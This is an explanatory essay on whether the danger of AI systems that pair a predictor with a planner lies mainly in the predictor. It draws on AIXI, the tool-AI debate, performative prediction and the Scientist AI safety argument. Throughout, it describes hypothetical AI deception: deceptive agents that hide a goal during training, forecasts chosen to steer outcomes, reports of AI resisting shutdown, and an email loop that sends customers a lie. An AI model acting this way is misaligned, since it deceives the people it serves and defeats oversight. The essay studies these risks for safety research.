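# Whether the Risk of AI Systems That Combine a Predictor with a Planner Lies Mainly in the Predictor

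## What predictors and planners are, and what it means to locate the risk in one

A predictor is a model that, given a context, outputs probabilities for what is true or what comes next. A planner selects actions by their expected results. Weather models and spam filters are predictors. A large language model also starts out as one, because its developers first train it to forecast the next word of a text. A predictor combined with a planner can act in pursuit of a goal, for example by sending messages, running code or spending money. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that organisations already use such systems, most of them built on language models, to answer customers, process documents and write software.

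A safety test, licence or legal duty has to specify what it applies to, and the predictor and the planner may come from different firms. People who worry about advanced AI have disagreed since at least 2011 about which part the danger comes from. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "the risk lies mainly in the predictor" can mean several different things.

### A program that sends email

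Suppose a company wants its customers to renew a subscription. It owns a model that takes in a customer's history and a draft email, and outputs the probability that the customer will renew after reading it. The model is a predictor and sends nothing. A short program turns its forecasts into action:

```
best_score = 0
for email in candidate_emails:
    score = probability_of_renewal(email, history)
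    if score > best_score:
        best_score, best_email = score, email
send(best_email)
```

The planner is the loop and the comparison inside it. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, which calls the model once per draft, stores the correspondence and passes the winning draft to the mail server. The system's affordances are the actions it can take. So far it can only send email, but the company could add other actions, such as granting discounts or charging a card, without changing the model or the loop.

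As it stands, the program sends one email and stops. It becomes an agent when the scaffold waits for the customer's answer, adds it to the history, runs the loop again and keeps going until the customer renews. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an agent in much this way, as a system that interacts with its environment in cycles, where each action depends on the history of earlier actions and perceptions. Reid and colleagues apply a similar test to language models: a system without a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing does not count as an agent. (They divide the surrounding software into a "harness", which runs the cycle, and a "scaffold", which supplies tools and memory. Here "scaffold" covers both.)

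A planner needs forecasts of what will follow from its own actions. Suppose the company's records show that customers who received a thank-you note nearly always renewed, but staff sent notes only to loyal customers. A model fitted to those records will score thank-you notes highly, and the program will send them to people on whom they have no effect. The program needs the probability that a customer will renew if the program itself sends the note. According to Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, the key difference between an agent's model and ordinary sequence prediction is that each forecast may depend on the agent's own actions.

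The planner does not have to be a separate piece of code. In Reid and colleagues' description of an agent built on a language model, the model does the planning and the software translates its outputs into actions. If someone tells the agent to get a customer to renew, for example, the model writes a strategy and then an email. The program may contain no list of candidate actions and no comparison of their scores. Developers strengthen the model's tendency to plan with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Predictor and planner are therefore functions, and a single set of model parameters can perform both.

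### The two parts in one equation

On paper, at least, the functions come apart cleanly. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, designed to act well in any computable environment without knowing beforehand which one it is in. In each cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, up to a last cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

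$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is the predictor. Everything to its left is the planner.

| Symbols | What they do | Part |
|---|---|---|
| $q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m$ | Admit only programs $q$ that, run on a universal computer $U$ with the agent's actions as input, reproduce the past and generate the future under consideration | Predictor |
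| $2^{-\ell(q)}$ | Weights each program by its length $\ell(q)$ in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more | Predictor |
| $\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\sum_{o_m r_m}$ | Average over what the environment might do, using the predictor's weights | Planner |
| $\max$, $\arg\max$ | Take the best action at each step | Planner |
| $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ | Adds up the reward from now to the last cycle, which is the goal | Planner |

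Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about how the world works. A program ten bits long gets a weight of 1 in 1,024, one of twenty bits gets about 1 in a million, and any program that fails to reproduce what the agent has already seen gets zero. The remaining programs together give a relative weight to every possible future. The planner then alternates between averaging over the environment's responses and maximising over the agent's actions, much as a chess program alternates between its opponent's moves and its own. Veness and colleagues divide the agent the same way, calling the search "planning" and the weighted mixture of programs "learning".

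On this division, the goal belongs to the planner. AIXI's predictor forecasts rewards along with everything else, but nothing in it favours high rewards over low ones. Putting a minus sign in front of the bracket would make the agent seek the lowest expected reward, with no change to the predictor.

The planner can be written in half a line, but running it would take far too much computation. Veness and colleagues give the running time of the naive search as $O(|\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{X}|^m)$, which is the number of possible pairs of action and perception, raised to the power of the number of steps the search looks ahead. If the email program has 1,000 drafts to choose from and sorts replies into ten kinds, one exchange gives 10,000 combinations. Three exchanges give a trillion, and five give $10^{20}$.

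AIXI's predictor sums over all programs, which no computer can finish doing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, names this as the main difficulty with both the agent and the measure. Hutter constructed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, and showed that it beats any agent limited to time $t$ and program length $l$, but its computing time is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$. For a program length of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ already exceeds $10^{30}$.

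Working systems approximate both the planner and the predictor. Veness and colleagues replaced the planner's full search with one that samples promising branches, and the predictor's mixture of all programs with a method from data compression. Their agent learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

A predictor can do much of a planner's searching. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{200}$ possible strings of fifty words, far too many for the loop in the program above to check. In practice a language model, which is a predictor, would write a few dozen plausible drafts to serve as `candidate_emails`, and so would do most of the searching before the loop began.

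### Tools, oracles and a forklift

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records an early argument about whether the predictor is the part to fear, held by phone and email between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky sketched a program much like the email program: it scored every action with a `prediction_function`, then reported the highest-scoring one without carrying it out. He asked which function would concern Tallinn. Tallinn chose the prediction function because he thought the rest was too easy to add. A trivial "master" program could repeatedly query the predictor for, say, the internet traffic that would most reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and send it. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was probably trivial and that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about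 a person using it to gain control of the world.

The following year Karnofsky published the idea in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. In his account, a "tool" and an "agent" both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. In the email program, the two differ only in the last line, which is `show(best_email)` for the tool and `send(best_email)` for the agent. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the tool where they can separate the two steps, and that there is no reason to expect its reports to be deceptive, since nothing in a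 tool instructs it to maximise anything in the world. He distinguished the tool from the "oracle" of earlier discussions, which he took to be an agent that is confined and allowed only to answer questions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal was simple only when stated in English. He listed four components that nobody had explained: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a method for finding good plans without trying them all, and a way to explain the result. He illustrated the search for plans with Rubik's Cube. Predicting exactly what a sequence of turns does to the cube takes very little computation, but by his account researchers needed about thirty years to establish that some positions require twenty moves and to produce a program that solves any position within twenty.

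Yudkowsky's objection to the explaining step is harder to assess. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. To be useful to a person, a system like that needs a criterion for selecting what to show. If the criterion is the accuracy of the user's beliefs, the program may select reports that come true because the user believes them. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. This danger is real for a program that chooses its reports by their effects on the reader. Karnofsky's argument holds for a program that prints twenty drafts with a percentage beside each, because it doesn't choose reports that way. The dispute therefore depends on whether very capable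 predictors could keep their output that simple.

In his emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn passes on three classes of design from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), then forthcoming: oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The book also discusses tools. The email model with a display is an oracle. With a `send` command and a stop after each request, it is a genie, and if it manages the customer accounts year after year on its own, it is a sovereign. The same predictor could be used in all three, and Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether anything more than a main loop separated them.

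Language models gave the dispute a concrete example. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued on economic grounds that tools would give way to agents. In response, the computer scientist Boaz Barak did not deny that people would build agents, but he expected specialisation rather than competition. He argued that most of the computation goes into training a very large, static model to predict, an "intelligence forklift" that a light adapter turns into a useful chatbot. He estimated that the forklift took 99.9% of the arithmetic spent on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to danger, and the estimate describes an early system. Reid and colleagues attribute much of current agents' skill to later training, such as reinforcement learning, in multi-step planning and tool use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic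 Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) revives the hope for a predictor without an adapter. It proposes "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals.

### Four claims about where the risk lies

The claim that the risk lies mainly in the predictor is meaningful only if it is about how the harm changes when we change one part and hold the other fixed. The harm can't be divided into shares, because it depends on both parts together, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. The email model alone sends nothing, and the program, with a coin toss in place of the model's forecast, sends junk.

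Suppose the program has twenty drafts for one customer. The model accurately predicts that the best honest draft has a 34% chance of bringing a renewal, and that a draft falsely warning that the customer's files will disappear at midnight has a 61% chance, so the program sends the false warning.

In this example, the predictor supplied most of the ability. With a poor model in its place, the program could no longer pick out the lie that works, whereas a better search would add almost nothing, because checking twenty drafts is easy. For a Rubik's Cube, the planner supplies most of the ability, and a negotiation over many exchanges might fall somewhere in between.

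The harmful aim in this example, winning renewals by any means, comes from a line of code that compares drafts only on renewal, not from the predictor. The predictor correctly forecast that a frightened customer would probably renew. The answer would change if the predictor also wrote the drafts and had acquired a tendency to threaten, perhaps from the writings of fraudsters or from training that scored it on renewals. The same loop would then receive a list full of threats. A system's capability, which is what it can do if it tries, can come from a different part than its propensity, which is what it tends to do.

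A third claim is that the predictor is the scarce part, the one a would-be builder lacks. A beginner can write the loop in an afternoon, but training the model requires records of a great many emails and their results, and possibly a large computing budget. If the company then publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model, the predictor is no longer scarce, although it contributes as much ability as before. A fraudster may still lack an affordance, such as a list of addresses or a mail server that spam filters trust.

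Regulators need to know where to intervene, and the other answers don't settle that. Even if the predictor supplies nearly all the ability, the cheapest safeguard may be an employee who approves each email before it goes out. Conversely, the bad aim may come entirely from a six-line program, but if thousands of people write such programs in private, nobody can inspect them. The models those programs call may come from three firms, so a law regulating the predictor could do the most good. Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about where to intervene but agreed on much of the rest. Both thought the predictor would be powerful and the master program probably easy to write. Tallinn wanted safety-minded developers to be the ones who built the predictor, while Karnofsky wanted security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

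## How a predictor can cause harm with no planner attached

Without its loop and its `send` command, the email program is just a model that prints probabilities. People still read those probabilities and act on them, which is enough to cause some kinds of harm.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, it will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public-health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

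Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecasts of bank failure. If the forecast for a bank is under 50%, its depositors stay calm and its chance of failure is 5%. Otherwise, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. A forecast of 20% would be wrong because publishing it makes the chance 5%, and a forecast of 70% would be wrong because publishing it makes the chance 90%. Only forecasts of 5% and 90% are accurate. A model judged only on accuracy could therefore give either one, even though publishing the 90% forecast makes the bank much more likely to fail.

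Some detail of the training then determines which forecast the model settles on. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and retrains its model each year on what happened after the last forecasts. If the model starts by forecasting a 20% chance of failure, 5% of the banks fail and retraining moves the forecast to 5%. If it starts at 60%, 90% of them fail, and the forecast moves to 90% and stays there because every new year of data confirms it. The model has no preference for bank runs, and only its starting value led to this result. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" when retraining on the data it has produced would leave it unchanged. An auditor who compared the 90% forecasts with the results would find nothing wrong.

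A model that selects its forecasts for their expected score behaves differently, because it chooses whichever forecast makes the outcome easier to predict. One common score is the squared error, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0. An accurate forecast of $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.09 at 90%, so the model would choose the 5% forecast, which keeps depositors calm. But if a calm bank had a 15% chance of failing, the expected error of the calm forecast would be 0.1275, and the model would choose the 90% forecast, which starts the run.

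Such a model can even score better by making an inaccurate forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The accurate forecast is 75%, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183, because the coin is more predictable.

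Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never equals the true chance. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scores that make the gap arbitrarily small, but the stakes under these scores vary enormously between probabilities. They prove that no such score exists for three or more outcomes. Their simulations use simple invented environments, so the size of the errors there is only a rough guide to practice. They also show that forecasts become accurate if training holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast, as the newspaper's yearly retraining does, though chance determines which accurate forecast emerges.

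It is unclear whether language models would choose forecasts for their effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from. Training therefore favored neither accounting for its predictions' influence nor ignoring it.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. On a few occasions, chosen at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and awards a score. On all other occasions people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. With $F$ for the quantity in question and $o$ for the answer, the reward is

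$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if not, and $S$ is a score that is highest, on average, for an honest estimate. An answer that nobody reads can't change the event, and an answer that people do read earns nothing however much it changes. The best policy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

A health authority wants this kind of prediction for an epidemic. For the bank, the oracle will predict 5% if depositors would stay calm without hearing a prediction, and publishing that figure keeps them calm. If they would run without hearing one, it will predict 90%, even though publishing 5% would have saved the bank.

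The design costs a good deal of usefulness. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. A company due to earn 10, for example, gets a forecast of 10 and then earns 13. (The self-consistent forecast would have been 17.5.)

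The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, users must ask about a hundred questions to produce one training example, and they don't get to see that answer. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. An automatic process must also be able to check the result. For example, the oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids some of these drawbacks by hiding answers only in the oracle's internal planning model.

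Other remedies don't require hiding the predictor's answers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers predictors that advise on a decision, and proves that they have no incentive to influence it if they compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss. So far the supporting experiments come from a toy environment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which develops the Scientist AI proposal, would have the model estimate the chance of failure separately for each forecast that might appear. The scaffold then picks among the self-consistent forecasts by explicit, audited criteria. For the bank, the criterion could simply be a preference for calm. This amounts to adding a small planner whose rule an auditor can read.

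### Predicting a dangerous author

If a prompt reads like the opening of a scam letter, a language model that predicts accurately will write the rest of the letter. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model could also predict the work of authors who may not exist yet. They note that in 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve, asking a model for outstanding work increasingly means asking it to predict what an AI would produce, and that AI may be hostile.

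Suppose a user asks a model to continue a document, dated next year, that presents a complete method for making advanced AI safe. The model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 that human researchers will have written such a document by then, and 1 in 1,000 that a hostile AI will have published a convincing fake to manipulate readers. Given that the document exists, the odds are ten to one that it is the fake, so the model will most likely write what it predicts the fake would contain. Adding signs of quality to the prompt may increase the risk, since they can make human authorship even less likely. The model doesn't have to be as clever as the AI it imitates, although a weak model would presumably produce a weak imitation.

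Hubinger and colleagues support this mainly by argument. They report that GPT-3.5, when asked to write an article about the future of AI, attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". But that version had been trained further after learning to predict, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. In their informal tests, GPT-3.5 also tended to treat newspaper articles with future dates as inauthentic. A model that treats its prompt as fiction isn't predicting what a real future AI would write, so the danger depends on how literally later models interpret their prompts.

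Most of the remedies are meant to make the model more likely to predict text by a human author. Developers can label training texts with their date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a trustworthy source. They can remove AI-written text from the training data, though some will remain, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wants. Users can describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips. None of this helps if the model's predictions allow for a hostile AI that already exists and is faking the evidence. The simplest remedy is to ask only for work people could plausibly have done, but this gives up any superhuman ability the model has.

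Bengio and colleagues would rewrite most of the texts the model learns from as records that a certain person made a certain claim. Users would then ask whether a claim is true instead of asking for more text. This would remove much of the reason to imitate authors, but so far the researchers have specified only what the rewriting must achieve and have no finished algorithm for it.

### Accurate answers in the wrong hands

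Karnofsky's worry about human misuse applies even to a model that only answers questions. Suppose a speculator who has bet against a bank asks which of its depositors would withdraw their money first if they heard a rumour. The bank's risk officer might ask the same question to protect the bank, and an honest model would give both the same answer. The speculator does the planning, so the model needs no aims or tools to contribute to the harm, and a more accurate model would help the speculator more.

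Hiding some of the answers during training, as Armstrong and O'Rourke propose, does not prevent this, because the speculator wants an honest answer. The usual remedy is to refuse some questions. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with staying silent, and the system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set threshold. The risk officer then loses the answer too, unless the system can distinguish the risk officer from the speculator, and the speculator may be able to split the question into parts that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and adversarial questions from their safety argument. The guardrail is also separate from the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one.

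### Aims that nobody specified

Training adjusts a model until its outputs score well, but it doesn't determine how the model produces them. Hubinger and colleagues list several things a large language model might be. One is a plain model of the world that outputs the most likely text. Another is a "deceptive agent", which has some other goal and predicts well during training only because good predictions keep it in use. The two could write the same text during training. Training a model purely to predict might produce the deceptive agent, though this is a conjecture.

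The main argument against a predictor becoming a deceptive agent is that training tends to favour simple solutions. A goal such as satisfying human preferences takes a lot of information to specify, so it may be simpler for a model to have some crude goal of its own and work out what its trainers want to see as it goes along. Prediction gives a model little reason to do this, because once it understands the world, the instruction to report what comes next adds almost nothing to its complexity. A deceptive agent would also need to care about the future and know its own situation, but next-word training gives no direct reward for results in the distant future and little reward for a model knowing that it is in training.

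Hubinger and colleagues also describe how the argument could fail. A model needs some rule for what "comes next" means in situations its training data never covered, and they concede that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be a compact one. Predicting people also requires some representation of long-term planning, because people plan. Later training, especially reinforcement learning, could lead the model to use that representation for its own planning. Hubinger and colleagues still think prediction training is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent.

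Bengio and colleagues cite mounting evidence that current AI systems deceive people and resist being shut down. But much of it comes from assistants that went through reinforcement learning after they had learned to predict, so it can't show which stage was responsible. They also suggest that learning to imitate human writing may itself instil human drives such as self-preservation. If a model trained only to predict wrote a plea against being shut down, it might simply be imitating the many fictional machines that do so. One test would be to change the prompt to suggest a different writer. An imitated wish should then disappear, while an aim of the model's own should keep showing up. A capable deceiver could hide its aim from this test as well, which is why Hubinger and colleagues want tools that examine a model's internal workings.

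Bengio and colleagues propose restricting how the model is trained. It learns from a fixed set of data, and developers never reward or select a version of it for the effects of its answers, even when they choose which saved version to release. A dangerous model could then arise only by accident. Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of such an accident, but they don't rule out a hidden optimiser inside the model. Under this proposal, developers must also give up the kind of reinforcement learning that Reid and colleagues credit for much of current agents' skill.

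### How capable the predictor has to be

A forecast can change its own outcome if people act on it. Even a crude credit-scoring formula can push borrowers into default if lenders trust it. Choosing forecasts for their effects takes more ability, because the model has to estimate how readers will react.

Misuse requires a model that tells people something they couldn't easily have found out otherwise. A mediocre model may be enough to help a swindler, while helping an expert do something new and dangerous takes a very good one. A weak model can continue a scam letter, but to predict a hostile superhuman AI, a model must at least understand that such a system could exist and what it might try. Hubinger and colleagues consider this within ordinary human ability. How much harm the output could do depends on how well the model imitates such a system.

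Only the deceptive agent clearly requires a very capable predictor. It would have to know that it is in training, work out which answers its trainers want, and keep giving those answers to get something it could get only later.

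## The argument that a system limited to honest prediction has bounded risk

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, believes that developers could train even a very capable predictor with almost no risk of getting a deceptive agent. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit he founded, is trying to build such a predictor, called Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety argument for the design.

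*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), divides agency into three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier fitted to observations in the ordinary way is not goal-directed, but it acquires a preference if its developers count each example of one class twice.

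In the email program, the model supplies the intelligence, the comparison of scores supplies the goal, and `send` is the affordance. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of these greatly reduces the risk. A system can't affect the world without affordances, and it has no reason to use them in any particular direction if it has no goals. LawZero therefore wants a system with as much intelligence as possible and few goals or affordances. But a system that answers questions always has some affordances, because people act on its answers, so most of the design is meant to keep goals out.

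### From documents to probabilities

People write to persuade, sell or entertain, and a model that learns to continue their texts also learns how they pursue those goals. Most of Scientist AI's training data records who claimed what, which is meant to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues reserve a separate, factual form for direct measurements, proofs and program outputs. If the internet filled up with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, while Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make them.

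Users want to know whether claims are true, but the training data mostly shows only that someone made them. When training requires the model to explain why someone made a claim, the model must also estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation. This gives the model practice with factual questions even in fields where nearly all the evidence is hearsay.

The model's estimates should approach the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement after weighing every hypothesis by its initial plausibility and by how well it explains the data. Suppose the model starts with a 50% probability that a drug works, and then reads that the manufacturer says it does. If manufacturers say this about 95% of drugs that work and 80% of drugs that don't, the probability becomes

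$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.80}\approx 54\%$$

A thousand websites repeating the claim would hardly change the probability that the drug works, because copying would explain why they all repeat it. A clinical trial whose result is nine times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't would raise the probability to 91%.

Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends only on the data, the initial plausibilities and the kind of model, not on the answer's effects. An honest answer can therefore be wrong. No computer can calculate the posterior exactly for every statement, so a neural network approximates it. A second component, the generator, proposes intermediate statements that might help, such as "the trial was randomised", and the network estimates how likely each is. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading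 or self-serving arguments, since only the network that evaluates them has to be neutral.

### Training that ignores results

Bengio and colleagues' rule of consequence invariance forbids rewarding or selecting a model for the real or predicted effects of its answers. The model can still learn what its answers would cause. For example, it can be trained on the question of how likely a bank run would be if it answered "90%". Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. Effects that people later observe may enter the next training run, but only as ordinary records.

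Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, which they illustrate with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. If the model publishes any probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor with a hidden goal of getting the marker to +10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the goal.

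A symmetry test would catch a predictor that steers the marker toward +10. If a model has no preferred position for the marker, swapping left and right everywhere should not change its behaviour, so it must push the marker right at −5 exactly as hard as it pushes it left at +5. The predictor that steers toward +10 fails because it pushes right in both places. However, one that steers toward zero passes, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, but do not analyse this. A bank run and a calm week, for instance, are not obviously mirror images.

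Their formal condition applies to the training process, because a partly trained model will make lopsided errors by accident. They prove that the Bayesian posterior itself has the symmetry. The remaining risk is that training passes through, or stops at, a dangerous model before reaching that posterior.

### The guardrail and its threshold

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. It measures the increase as a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 when the system doesn't answer and 2 in 1,000 when it does, the increase is about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the answer.

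Small increases in risk can accumulate over many answers. With a threshold of 0.1, each answer could raise the odds of harm by about 10%. If the effects of a hundred such answers multiplied, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, and the chance of harm would go from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the total increase over the system's whole deployment. They assume that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would stay within this limit, and they say developers must check this assumption for each harm and each deployment.

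### The theorem

Because the predictor also serves as the guardrail, it could cause a disaster by repeatedly reporting that harmful answers are safe. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, behind its own guardrail, it would push the odds of the specified harm over the total limit. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

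Both factors are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any one band when the networks are random and untrained. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

| Band | Dangerous before training, per billion | Dangerous after training, per billion | Multiplied by | Chance that training ends in this band |
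|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large error | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Medium error | 4 | 200 | 50 | 30% |
| Small error | 2 | 60 | 30 | 60% |

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 4 in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 50, so the theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to 200 in a billion, or one in 5 million. The actual probability is 98 in a billion, which is the average of the "after training" column weighted by the last column. If training could multiply the dangerous share by 250 million, the bound would be 100% and would not limit the probability at all.

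The proof is a few lines of averaging, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants that $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. The safety argument therefore depends on both factors being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They also say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

Their argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio compared this to winning at Go by luck. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$. The 2026 paper considers a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. If each user's decline takes 100 harmful messages, the guardrail has to approve 10,000 of them. If each error had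 a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of approving them all would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

Bengio and colleagues give this figure only for a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A single mistaken belief, such as that gradual influence never hurts anyone, might lead the model to approve all 10,000 messages. The relevant probability is then the probability of that one belief, which could be far greater than $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous errors could be far less rare if they lie along the directions in which predictors with similar scores vary most.

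Bengio and colleagues expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident. For example, Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that a model might start using its representation of human planning to make its own plans. If that also helped the model predict, training could favour it for its accuracy alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar errors to see whether the quantities that steer training also identify the dangerous ones. Experimenters could also refute a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

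The argument also assumes that a question in factual form has the same meaning in the model as it does for users. When an audience member at Bengio's 2025 talk asked which part might prove hardest, he named this one. He had arguments that the meanings of the model's internal statements shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule it out.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not errors caused by too little data or computation, or training data that someone has selected to steer the result. Its harm estimates also come from the ideal posterior, so the guardrail may miss a hazard if the data contains no evidence of it, and the theorem will still hold.

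Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system, though they think two rules might be enough for a public version. The first would allow only factual questions, and the second would forbid questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. The second rule would block both the bank's risk officer and the speculator.

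The argument also excludes cases where several predictors interact. For example, two newspapers might each publish a forecast of a bank's failure that is too mild to trigger their own guardrails, but the two forecasts together might start a run on the bank. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The exclusion of agents built on top of the predictor matters most for where the risk lies. Suppose the company replaces the model in its email program with a perfect Scientist AI. The model honestly estimates 34% for the best honest draft and 61% for the false warning about the customer's files, so the loop still sends the warning. Every assumption of the theorem can be true in this case. The predictor has no hidden goal, and the program's goal is in the loop, where anyone can read it.

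A guardrail that counted deceiving customers as a harm might withhold the 61% estimate, but whoever writes the loop can leave the guardrail out. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent someone from using the predictor in an agent. If their argument is right, developers can make it very unlikely that a harmful aim comes from the predictor, but an agent with such an aim could still use the predictor to pick out a lie that works.

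### Making the predictor into an agent

Bengio also wants to build agents. His April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. He made a stronger claim a year later, telling Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be reused to build and train an agent with the same kind of guarantees.

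Such an agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. For the email program, the predictor could estimate how likely the customer is to renew without anyone deceiving them. The honest draft might then score 33% and the false warning 1%, so the same loop would send the honest draft.

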